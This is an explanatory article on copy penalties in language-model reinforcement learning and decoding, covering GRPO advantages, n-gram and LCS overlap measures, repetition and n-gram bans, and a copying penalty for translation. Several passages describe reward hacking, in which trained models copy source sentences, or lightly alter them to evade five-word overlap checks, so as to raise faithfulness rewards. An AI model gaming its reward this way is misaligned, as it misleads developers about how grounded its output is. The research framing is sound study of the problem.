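# Copy penalties and text that must be reproduced exactly

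## What copy penalties are and which text must be copied exactly

A copy penalty is a deduction that developers apply to a language model when its output shares wording with its prompt or with a source document in the prompt. The deduction can lower the model's score during training or the probability of individual words as the model writes. It is meant to discourage pasted text where the reader wanted a summary or an explanation. However, some source text, called a must-copy span, has to be reproduced exactly for the output to be faithful. For example, a summary of a court ruling needs the parties' names as the ruling spells them, and an answer about a software library needs the library's commands letter for letter. A penalty that counts all shared wording also penalizes these spans.

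### How reinforcement learning trains a text generator

Developers often apply copy penalties during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the scores that a scoring function gives them. In ordinary supervised training, a developer instead supplies a prompt with a finished answer and adjusts the model until it produces answers like that one. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning for text in the usual terms. The prompt is the starting state, and each new token (a word or a piece of one) is an action that extends the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The scoring function then gives the finished text a numerical score, called the reward.

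Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Each update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. Over many prompts, the policy drifts towards whatever the scoring function rewards. To limit the drift, trainers commonly subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

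A raw reward means little until there is some way to tell whether it is high or low for that particular prompt. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call a cornerstone of training for reasoning, drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*) and measures each one against the others:

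$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, the weight the update uses to make that answer more or less likely. Four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. In the basic version, every token is given its answer's advantage, whether or not that token affected the score.

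### Why copying earns reward

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages on a question and the model writes an answer from them. Developers want the passages to support the answer, so one common reward is the share of its sentences that a second model, the checker, judges to be supported. A sentence copied from a passage nearly always passes this check, since the passage contains it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared copied and self-written sentences on ASQA, a set of open questions with long answers. The sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself failed the check 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied; for Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was 3.2. The checker alone does not explain this gap, which also appears in human labels. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers labeled by human annotators, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported according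 to the labels, against 1.9% of copied ones.

The incentive fits in one line of algebra. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that pass the check, $s_a$ the share of self-written sentences that pass, and $\rho$ the fraction of sentences that are copies. The average reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the human figures, an answer entirely in the model's own words scores 0.878 on average, while one made entirely of pasted sentences scores 0.981. Copying therefore raises the score without making the model's own writing any more reliable. GRPO does little to correct this, because it scores each answer as a whole. Pham and colleagues examined the sentences whose probability GRPO changed in samples from untrained models. It raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and the passages supported. One model that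 they then trained with GRPO nearly doubled its copying.

Other rewards also favour copying. A copied sentence tends to score well on fluency because someone has already edited it, and on relevance because the search step chose the passage for its bearing on the question. Even ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, favours copying when the texts are news stories. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each news article scored higher on two of three ROUGE variants than any of the paper's trained models.

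A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted the reward to encourage. This is a case of Goodhart's law. Ramamurthy and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Copying may not always be a fault. The 2019 experiment trained summarisers on the choices of human raters, and the resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The raters had been told to mark down inaccuracy and redundancy, but had no instructions about copying. They preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts. The copied summaries were also mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, against 8 and 19 for a model that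 had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased more. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests that copying may be the easiest way to be accurate, or that raters in a hurry may have checked for copying because that check is quick. In either case, a penalty that stops such a model from copying removes its most reliable behaviour, and the model may not paraphrase accurately instead.

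### Copy penalties and repetition penalties

The bluntest copy penalty is an all-or-nothing rule. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a model that rewrites Catalan sentences in simpler language. The model receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the rule subtracts 0.5 if the output is identical to the source sentence, so changing one word is enough to avoid the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply when the human-written reference is also identical to the source, since some sentences need no simplifying.

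Graded penalties are harder to evade. Pham and colleagues tested the form $R - \lambda c(y)$, where $c(y)$ is the copy share, the fraction of the answer's words that lie inside verbatim matches of at least five words with the passages. They set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to the gap $s_c - s_a$, so that a copied sentence would earn no more reward on average than a self-written one. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) had earlier pursued the same goal by rewarding a summariser for phrases that do not occur in the source.

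A repetition penalty instead discourages a model from repeating itself. *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (2017) gives the example of a summariser that produced "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". The paper added a reward of −1 for every token identical to the one before it, and the summary then continued normally from "Marie Christina". This rule doesn't compare the output with the source, so a text could copy its entire source without penalty if the source contained no consecutive repeated tokens.

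Software that runs finished models does not always separate the two. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, describes three penalties in *sampling params*. The presence penalty and the frequency penalty count only the text generated so far, while the repetition penalty also counts the prompt. The repetition penalty in Hugging Face's Transformers library also counts the prompt for most current language models, according to the source comment that wassname (2026) reproduces in *hf transformers repetition penalty*. A user who turns on the repetition penalty to stop a model from looping therefore also makes it less likely to reuse words, including names, from the document it is summarising.

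The label can mislead in the other direction too. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) has a term called a copy penalty, but it compares a model's reasoning with the model's final answer and doesn't involve the source.

### Six kinds of text that must stay exact

Names, numbers, direct quotations, code, legal wording and technical terms are the main kinds of text that must be copied exactly. Altering the text causes a different kind of harm in each case.

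One sample article in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is about Solar Impulse 2, a solar aeroplane that bad weather delayed in China during an attempt to fly around the world. Bertrand Piccard was one of its pilots. If his first name were changed to Jacques, the sentence would still read well, but it would name his father, an ocean explorer, as the pilot. A reader would have no cue that the name was wrong, and looking it up would lead to the wrong person. The paper's paraphrasing models often made this kind of error, swapping one name in an article for another.

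The article also described a plane's overnight stop that stretched to two and a half weeks, which the summary from the model before any fine-tuning gave as "two weeks". That error is harmless, but the same kind of error in a medical dose could change 2.5 milligrams to 2, which is a fifth too small and looks just as plausible.

Quoted text must be copied exactly because readers take it to be the speaker's own words. Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Changing "good" to "useful" barely affects the meaning, but anyone who cites the altered sentence attributes to her words she did not write, and anyone who searches for it will not find it in her work.

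Almost any rewording can change what code does. In vLLM, `repetition_penalty=1.0` means that the repetition penalty is off, but the similarly named `presence_penalty=1.0` turns a different penalty on. If one replaces the other, the program runs without an error and the user gets different text, whereas a misspelt setting would normally cause an error.

Suppose a lease contains the words "the tenant shall give written notice", and someone summarizes this as "the tenant should let the landlord know". The summary omits both the obligation and the requirement that notice be in writing. A tenant who relies on it and telephones the landlord may not have given valid notice.

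A paraphraser may be tempted to replace technical terms because they look like ordinary phrases with synonyms. For example, the GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation. Variance also measures spread, but it is the square of the standard deviation. If a summary said "variance" instead, a programmer who followed it would give the best of the four answers above an advantage of 10 instead of 1.41.

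Text can be copied exactly and still mislead if it is credited to the wrong person or loses its context. An answer could easily copy Strathern's sentence exactly but credit it to the economist Charles Goodhart, because the law about measures is named after him. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only extract text from news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. One system falsely linked two exact fragments of a story about Mount Everest, following "More than 200 climbers have died" with "to clean up the trash". In the article, the climbers died trying to reach the summit, and the clean-up was a separate expedition. Most of the problems were milder. A pronoun or similar phrase had an unclear or missing referent in 15.4% of the summaries, while 1.1% had a false link like the Everest one.

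### Why overlap cannot separate the two kinds of copying

A string comparison works on characters or tokens, so Strathern's thirteen-word sentence produces the same match whether an answer quotes her by name to support a point or pastes the sentence in to avoid making one. The two uses differ in what the words do for the reader, which the comparison doesn't measure.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it matters which text a model copies. The researchers gave models long arithmetic problems with a few relevant statements among pages of filler, and measured how much of each the models copied into their step-by-step reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it had copied more of the relevant statements and less of the filler than when it answered wrongly, and five of six other models showed the same pattern. The researchers could tell relevant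 statements from filler because the program that generated the problems recorded which was which, but ordinary news articles and contracts have no such record. They also measured copying in reasoning, not in finished answers, so the results apply to names and quotations only by analogy.

Whether text should be copied exactly also depends on the application. Pham and colleagues' method gives no credit for copied sentences, but they accept that if an application needs verbatim quotation, a plain reward for supported sentences already produces it.

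GRPO can turn a small misplaced deduction into a large negative advantage. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are fully supported and earn 1.0, but one of them includes a lease clause that the user asked for and loses 0.05 for the overlap. The group's mean is now 0.9875 and its standard deviation is about 0.022, so the answer with the clause gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. A deduction of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which here comes entirely from the deduction. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that advantages grow when the rewards in a group hardly vary, and discusses a proposal to drop the division. *OR Else* (2026) gives the formula with a minimum value for the divisor, which reduces the effect only when the standard deviation is below that minimum. With the division,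 the update lowers the probability of the clause and of every correct sentence around it.

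## How overlap is measured and what it charges a faithful text

The size of a copy penalty depends on how the developer measures overlap, and the common measures give very different results for the same sentence. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the source document contains this sentence:

> Under Article 17 the controller shall erase personal data without undue delay, said the European Data Protection Board on 12 May 2025, citing 1,482 complaints.

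A model rewrites it as follows:

> On 12 May 2025 the European Data Protection Board cited 1,482 complaints and said that a controller must delete personal data 'without undue delay'.

The rewrite is faithful. It moves the date to the front and replaces "shall erase" with "must delete", but it keeps the date, the Board's name, the figure and the three words in quotation marks, which must all match the source. The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation and treat 1,482 as one word, so the source has 25 words and the rewrite has 24.

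The crudest rule compares whole texts. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* is

$$R = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{SARI}}{100} - P_{\text{copy}}\right) \cdot P_{\text{len}}$$

SARI is a simplification score out of 100 that compares the output with both the source and a human-written reference. $P_{\text{len}}$ reduces the reward for outputs that are too long. $P_{\text{copy}}$ deducts 0.5 only when the output is identical to its source, so it doesn't apply to the rewrite above. Measures that count partial matches penalize the rewrite more.

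### Counting shared words and phrases

Most of these measures look for shared n-grams. Fang and colleagues define the overlap rate of an output $y$ with a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{Overlap}_n(y \,\|\, x) = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i,\dots,y_{i+n-1}) \in \mathcal{N}_n(x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the length of the output and $\mathcal{N}_n(x)$ is the set of all n-grams in the prompt. The software slides a window of $n$ words along the output and calculates the fraction of positions where the window's contents appear anywhere in the prompt. A name that the output repeats three times is counted three times.

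With single words ($n = 1$), 18 of the rewrite's 24 words match, or 75%. The other six are "cited", "and", "that", "a", "must" and "delete". With trigrams ($n = 3$), 8 of 22 windows match, or 36%. With $n = 5$ the rate is 2 of 20, or 10%, and with $n = 10$ it is zero.

Fang and colleagues report the rate for $n = 3$ to measure how much a model copies overall, and for $n = 10$ to pick out passages too long to match by accident. On their arithmetic problems, at about 8,000 tokens, the trigram rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rewrite's 36% would be among the higher rates. The rewrite has no ten-word copies, whereas 52.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token windows were copies when the problems ran to 64,000 tokens. The comparison is loose because one sentence is much shorter than a reasoning trace, but the choice of $n$ clearly affects the rewrite's score more than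 anything about the sentence does.

The copy share that Pham and colleagues use also relies on windows, but it counts the words inside them:

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{word } j \text{ lies in a five-word window of } y \text{ that also occurs in } x\big]$$

Two five-word windows of the rewrite occur in the source: "the European Data Protection Board" and "personal data without undue delay". Together they contain 10 of the 24 words, so the copy share is 42%. The overlap rate for $n = 5$ was 10% because the same two matches are 2 of the 20 window positions. A developer who reads "five-word overlap" in a paper therefore needs to know whether it refers to the copy share or the overlap rate. The run "on 12 May 2025" is one word too short to count in either.

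Pham and colleagues' penalty weight ranges from 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the rewrite would lose between 0.030 and 0.051 of a maximum reward of 1. One unsupported sentence in a five-sentence answer lowers the reward by 0.2. The copying deduction is small, though GRPO can magnify it. A copy share of 42% is not unusual. Before any training on the faithfulness reward, copy shares on ASQA were 38.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 45.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

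### Measures that depend on order and run length

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of scores of the same name, which rise when a summary shares more wording with a human-written summary. A copy penalty compares the summary with its source instead and subtracts the score.

ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE metrics, measures overlap using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the output, and recall is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the comparison text. Many programs report an average of the two, called an F-score.

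The longest common subsequence in the example has seven words: "the European Data Protection Board", followed by "1,482 complaints". (The words "the controller", followed by "personal data without undue delay", tie with it.) That is 29% of the rewrite. The date can't join either list, because the rewrite moved it to the front. Suppose the model had instead kept the source's order:

> The European Data Protection Board said on 12 May 2025 that a controller must delete personal data 'without undue delay', and it cited 1,482 complaints.

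This version also has 24 words, contains the same facts and shares the same 18 words with the source. All 18 are now in the source's order, so the subsequence grows from 7 words to 18.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, proposed two measures that are sensitive to the length of each copied run. They wanted to describe how news organisations write summaries, not to train models. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each position it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, records that run as a fragment and continues after it. If nothing matches, it marks the word as new and moves on one word. With $F$ as the set of fragments, $|f|$ as the length of a fragment and $|S|$ as the length of the summary,

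$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

The first rewrite breaks into fragments of 4, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 5 words. They total 18 words, so coverage is 0.75, the same as the single-word overlap. Their squares sum to 72, so density is 3.0. In the version that keeps the source's order, the quotation, the Board's name and the date merge into one run of 15 words. That run alone contributes 225 to the sum of squares, and density rises to 9.6.

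| Measure | Order changed | Order kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, or coverage | 18 of 24 (75%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Shared trigrams | 8 of 22 (36%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Words in shared five-word windows | 10 of 24 (42%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Longest common subsequence | 7 of 24 (29%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Density | 3.0 | 9.6 |

Some of the increase is fair, since the second version follows the source more closely. But both versions contain the same must-copy spans. In the second, these match as one long run only because they stand next to each other, as they do in the source, with little more than "said the" and "on" between them. Pham and colleagues label a sentence as copied if its copy share is at least 0.5, so a developer using their rule would classify only the second version as copied.

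Density is awkward as a penalty because it has no fixed maximum. A summary that copied all 25 words of its source would have a density of 25, and one that copied a 100-word paragraph would have a density of 100. A trainer would have to rescale density before subtracting it from a reward between 0 and 1. Because the length of each copied passage is squared, one long quotation also raises density far more than many short names do. In a 40-word answer, a 13-word quotation adds 4.2 to density, while 13 separate one-word names add 0.3.

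ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence, can detect close copying that five-word windows miss. Pham and colleagues took sentences that their rule classed as the model's own and sorted them by ROUGE-L similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A model can therefore gain reward by following a passage closely while changing a word often enough to break up the windows. A ROUGE-L penalty would catch this, but it would also penalise an accurate sentence that happens to present its facts in the source's order.

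### A test that combines three measures

The copy penalty in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* combines n-grams with the longest common subsequence. The model watches a film clip, describes it, reasons about how a character would respond and then writes the character's next line. Part of its reward depends on how much the description and reasoning raise the probability that a second, frozen model assigns to the correct line. The model could raise that probability simply by drafting the line in its reasoning, which is part of the frozen model's input. Before calculating this part of the reward, the training code therefore deletes any reasoning sentence that copies the model's own answer.

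The code first lowercases both texts and removes tags, extra spaces and punctuation. It then calculates a recall for each reasoning sentence $s$ and answer $a$,

$$R_L(s, a) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s, a)}{\max(1, |a|)}$$

and flags the sentence if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sentence and the answer share an exact run of four words.
- They share an exact run of three words, and $R_L$ is above 0.5.
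- $R_L$ is above 0.8.

The second condition requires more than a shared trigram because short common phrases match by chance. The third condition covers sentences that contain most of the answer with small changes in between. The penalty is the fraction of reasoning sentences that the code flags, or 1 if it finds no usable sentence. The paper deliberately does not compare meaning, because good reasoning should be close in meaning to the answer.

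The paper lists the five-word line "I can't do this alone" as one of Frodo Baggins's catchphrases. Suppose the model's answer is that line, and its reasoning includes the sentence "Frodo feels he can't do this by himself". The two share the trigram "can't do this", and three of the answer's five words appear in order, so $R_L$ is 0.6 and the code flags the sentence. Film dialogue has many short lines like this one, and a few everyday words can be enough to exceed the threshold.

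The paper imposed a stricter rule on the roughly 2,300 examples it used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reasoning for these examples under instructions not to use any two consecutive words from the target line. If a character's line addressed Harry Potter by his full name, the reasoning could not include "Harry Potter".

A developer could easily reuse this test to compare an output with a source document. The invented rewrite shares only seven words in order with the 25-word source, which gives a recall of 0.28, well below both thresholds. But it also contains two exact four-word runs, "on 12 May 2025" and "European Data Protection Board", and either one is enough to flag the whole sentence. Because the rewrite is a single sentence, it would get the maximum penalty of 1, the same as if the model had pasted the source unchanged.

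### What normalisation does to quotations, numbers and code

Removing punctuation also removes quotation marks, so the software can no longer distinguish 'without undue delay' as a marked quotation from the same three words pasted without credit. A developer who wants to treat quotations differently has to find them before removing the punctuation.

How a number in the text is matched depends on what replaces its punctuation. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, a widely available implementation, replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space. The figure 1,482 becomes two words, "1" and "482", which match separately. With this method, the first rewrite shares 19 of 25 words and 9 of 23 trigrams with the source. The extra trigram is "1 482 complaints". Under the earlier count, the figure was not part of any matching trigram.

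The same default breaks up code. The setting `repetition_penalty=1.0` is one word to software that splits text at spaces, but the replacement turns it into four, "repetition penalty 1 0", so the setting alone meets the four-word condition of the role-playing test. The underscore and equals sign don't count, although the program needs them.

Some evaluation code also deletes "a", "an" and "the". In the example, this leaves the rewrite with 22 words and lowers its copy share from 42% to 23%. The Board's name no longer counts, because it has four words and reached the five-word minimum only with the "the" that came before it in both texts. The same sentence can therefore get different copy shares, which makes them hard to compare across papers unless the papers describe their normalisation.

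### Which required text each measure penalises

Measures that count single shared words penalize names and figures most. Of the 18 words that the first rewrite shares with the source, 11 belong to the date, the Board's name, the figure or the quotation. Three more make up "controller" and "personal data", which European data-protection law defines. Only the other four, "on", "the", "said" and "complaints", are ordinary wording.

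Making the rewrite more informative by adding "under Article 17" worsens its score, raising the overlap to 21 of 27 words, or 78%. Shortening it to "The European Data Protection Board cited 1,482 complaints on 12 May 2025" raises the overlap to 11 of 12 words, or 92%, because almost nothing is left except the facts. A model could lower the score by adding words of its own, even if the reader didn't need them.

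Most isolated shared words produce no trigram match, but all eight matching trigrams in the first rewrite include words from a must-copy span. Two overlap the date, three the Board's name and three the quotation. Four of the eight lie wholly inside such a span, so changing the surrounding words wouldn't remove those matches. The figure produces no match because the rewrite changes "citing" to "cited" and has "and" after "complaints". A two-word name such as Bertrand Piccard is too short to fill a trigram, so it produces no match whenever the model changes the words on both sides.

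Longer windows match fewer of these short items. The date no longer matches at five words, and the Board's name no longer matches at six. What still matches tends to be longer text that must be exact throughout. Strathern's sentence about measures and targets has 13 words, so a five-word test covers all of it, and a ten-word test finds four matching windows. The lease wording "the tenant shall give written notice" has six words. The title *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* has eight, and an answer that cites the paper needs all of them. Statutory clauses and blocks of code are often longer still. Changing a neighbouring word doesn't prevent these matches, because the whole run has to stay. The minimum length that triggers a penalty thus determines which kinds of faithful text are penalised, which is why some developers treat it as a possible fix.

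Real news summaries show the same pattern. Grusky and colleagues printed one example from each of four older datasets, chosen for scores close to the dataset's average. One is the headline "Seve gets invite to US Open", for an article about the golfer Seve Ballesteros. The only phrase of two or more words it shares with the article's opening is "US Open". A trigram penalty would not apply to the headline, while a single-word penalty would count at least "Seve", "US" and "Open", half of its words.

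Their New York Times example shares the seven-word run "Toy Manufacturers of America and its landlord". The first four words are an organisation's name, and the other three could have been different. A five-word window would penalise the name along with the optional words because it can't separate them. The problem is worse in short summaries. Those in the *Newsroom* collection average 26.7 words, so one four-word name makes up 15% of a typical summary.

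### How much correct answers overlap with their sources

A copy penalty could treat most overlap as suspicious if correct answers rarely shared wording with their sources. In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the human reference answers in three question-answering datasets reuse the wording of the passages. Their main subject is a method for revising generated text, but they needed this measurement too.

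ClapNQ has long answers that people composed from a single passage, and the researchers used its 300 answerable development questions. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and they kept only the 1,814 questions with answers of at least five tokens. PubMedQA uses medical abstracts, and the reference answer is the abstract's conclusion, which the researchers withheld from the input. They ignored capitals, punctuation and articles when counting. Where a question had several reference answers, they used the one most favourable to each measure, so the overlap figures tend to be high.

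| Reference answers | CoQA | ClapNQ | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that occur in the source | 99.1% | 97.6% | 60.0% |
| Word pairs absent from the source | 6.5% | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Longest shared run, as a share of the answer | 91.9% | 53.7% | 12.8% |
| Answers that are a single run from the source | 79.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

A single-word penalty is nearly useless on ClapNQ because a pasted passage scores 100% overlap and a correct reference answer scores 97.6%. Run length separates the two better, since only 4.0% of the ClapNQ answers are one continuous piece of the passage, and most combine material from two or more sentences. But the longest shared run still makes up more than half of the average answer, so a penalty on five-word windows would also penalise much of the text in correct answers.

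Even run length doesn't help much on CoQA, because four in five correct answers are phrases copied from the passage. On those questions, a model that avoided copying would have to avoid the reference answer.

PubMedQA is a better case for a copy penalty. Most of the word pairs in its answers are new, and 52.0% of the answers have fewer than half of their content words in the abstract. But 60.0% of all the words still occur there, even though the answers are conclusions that sum up the findings in fresh sentences. Some of these are ordinary words such as "of" and "with", which any two English texts on the same subject will share. A penalty based on single-word overlap would deduct for those too.

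The scores for deliberate copying differ just as much. For each question, Jafari and colleagues picked the source sentence that best matched the reference answer and scored its word overlap with that answer from 0 to 100. The sentences averaged 67.6 on ClapNQ and 34.7 on PubMedQA. A trainer who rewards similarity to the ClapNQ references while penalising similarity to the passages therefore rewards and penalises much of the same wording.

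These figures include all shared wording, even wording the writer could have changed. For a ClapNQ question about the location of the Narmada river, the reference answer joins two phrases from the passage, "a river in central India" and "rises from Amarkantak Plateau near Anuppur district". The writer could have changed "a river in central India" to "an Indian river" and "rises from" to "begins on". But the place names had to stay, and "Amarkantak Plateau near Anuppur district" is five words long, enough to count as copied.

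## Penalties applied word by word during generation

The penalties in this section act while the model is writing, whereas the overlap measures described so far need a finished text. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and beam search keeps several partial texts going and returns the one with the best overall score. The penalties lower the scores or probabilities of certain tokens just before the software picks, and they leave the model itself unchanged.

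### The repetition penalty

Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in *CTRL* (2019). A well-trained model that has to name the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability, but it leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding would reliably produce Canberra, but it tends to fall into repeating phrases. The paper therefore decodes almost greedily and discounts tokens that the text already contains:

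$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(x_i/(T \cdot I(i \in g))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(x_j/(T \cdot I(j \in g))\big)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities as it rises. The list $g$ holds the tokens generated so far, and $I$ equals $\theta$ for tokens on the list and 1 for all others. The paper recommends a $\theta$ of about 1.2. The formula works as intended only for positive scores. Dividing a score of −6 by 1.2 raises it to −5, so a program has to multiply negative scores by $\theta$ instead.

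In the paper, $g$ leaves out the prompt. The Transformers library usually includes the prompt, so its repetition penalty also works as a copy penalty. Suppose a model with this setting is summarising the invented data-protection document from the previous section and has just written "the European Data Protection". It gives "Board" a score of 18.0 and "Supervisor", which does not occur in the document, a score of 15.5. If these are the only two candidates and $T$ is 1, "Board" has a probability of 92% and "Supervisor" 8%. The penalty divides the score for "Board" by 1.2, which lowers it to 15.0 and its probability to 38%, while "Supervisor" rises to 62%. Greedy decoding then writes "European Data Protection Supervisor", a real but different EU body.

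The same $\theta$ can affect two models differently even if their original probabilities are identical. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 8.0 and 5.5 would also have given 92% and 8%. But with those scores, "Board" would have stayed ahead after the penalty, by 76% to 24%.

*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) illustrates repetition with the opening "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii. He was born in". GPT2-XL tends to continue with the same place names, and the paper proposes to suppress them with a penalty, even though they are the correct continuation. The paper notes that a penalty lasting for the whole text can distort its meaning, so its method ignores tokens from more than a set distance back (100 tokens in the main test). That limit wouldn't help here, because Honolulu appeared only a few words earlier. Human judges preferred the method's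 output to that of five other decoding methods, but they compared only 50 samples, and the paper did not test factual accuracy.

### Bans on repeated phrases

A stricter rule forbids any n-gram from occurring twice. At each step, the software finds every earlier occurrence of the last $n-1$ tokens. It then sets the probability of the token that came next in each case to zero, however high that probability was.

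Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020) warns against banning repeated two-word sequences in an article about New York, because the city's name could then appear only once. The problem is worse for a summary written by a decoder-only model, because the ban also counts the prompt, according to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Utilities for Generation*. Most current language models are of this type. If the source document mentions New York, the model can't write "York" after "New" in the summary, assuming that each word is a single token. It could write "New Jersey", or possibly "NEW YORK", since capital letters usually produce different tokens.

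A related option bans only n-grams that appear in the prompt. Hugging Face describes it as a way to make a model chattier. In the documentation's example, Alice tells Bob that she loves cats and asks what he loves. Without the ban, a small model has Bob repeat her words. With two-token sequences from the prompt banned, Bob answers that his cats are very cute. The ban works well here because Bob's reply doesn't need to reproduce any of Alice's message exactly.

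Banning only longer repeated sequences leaves most names intact. The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, recommends turning the ban off or setting it high in most cases. A high setting still breaks long quotations. If the ban covers ten-word sequences and Strathern's sentence is in the prompt, a model can write "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to" but can't write "be" next.

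### A copying penalty for machine translation

Some systems deliberately penalise source words. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines translation models that start from a general language model. The starting model, mBART, had learned to restore damaged text, which involves copying about 65% of the tokens, whereas a translator needs to copy fewer than 10%. The translation model kept some of this copying habit and translated "Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi" into German as "Feldherr Marshal Hussein Tantawi". Copying the man's name was correct, but copying "Marshal" was an error, because the German reference has "Feldmarschall".

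The paper's copying penalty multiplies the probability of every token that occurs in the source sentence by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\, p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ occurs in the source} \\ p(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty applies to names and numbers, but not to punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, a source word that was the most probable choice is overtaken only if a word from outside the source had more than 70% of its probability. The penalty therefore replaces copied words with translations only where the model's preference for copying was weak.

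Liu and colleagues counted a copied word as correct if it also appeared in the human reference translation and as an error otherwise. They tuned $\alpha$ to 0.7 on separate data and tested it on 3,003 English sentences. The rows marked with an asterisk below show each kind of copy as a share of all output words, calculated by multiplying the paper's rounded figures.

| | No penalty | $\alpha$ = 0.7 |
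|---|---|---|
| Copied words, as a share of the output | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Errors among copied words | 27.6% | 16.8% |
| Right copies* | 7.82% | 7.65% |
| Copying errors* | 2.98% | 1.55% |
| Copied proper nouns, as a share of the output | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Errors among copied proper nouns | 27.3% | 15.1% |
| Right copies of proper nouns* | 5.45% | 5.35% |
| Errors in proper nouns* | 2.05% | 0.95% |

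Errors fell by about half, while right copies fell by only about 2%. Proper nouns, which accounted for most of the copying, followed the same pattern and accounted for most of the improvement. On sentences originally written in English, which contain more copied names than sentences translated from German, right copies of proper nouns fell by about 4%, from 5.41% to 5.19% of the output. The paper doesn't examine which names the penalty removed. It also counts a copied word as right if the word appears anywhere in the reference, even if the output puts it in the wrong place.

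Lowering $\alpha$ below 1 reduces both the amount of copying and the error rate. Above 1 the factor becomes a bonus, and both rise. A bonus still helped a German-to-English model that was trained on medical documents and tested on documents about information technology, which need more copying. A factor of 1.2 raised its BLEU score, a measure of agreement with human translations, from 29.8 to 31.5.

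The Transformers library offers a similar bonus for prompt words, intended to reduce invented facts in summaries, but it can also lead a model to give a word from the prompt as a wrong answer. In Hugging Face's own example, the prompt mentions Alice and Bob and then asks for the third member's name. Without the bonus, a small model correctly answers that the name was not mentioned, but with a setting of 1.2, it answers "Bob".

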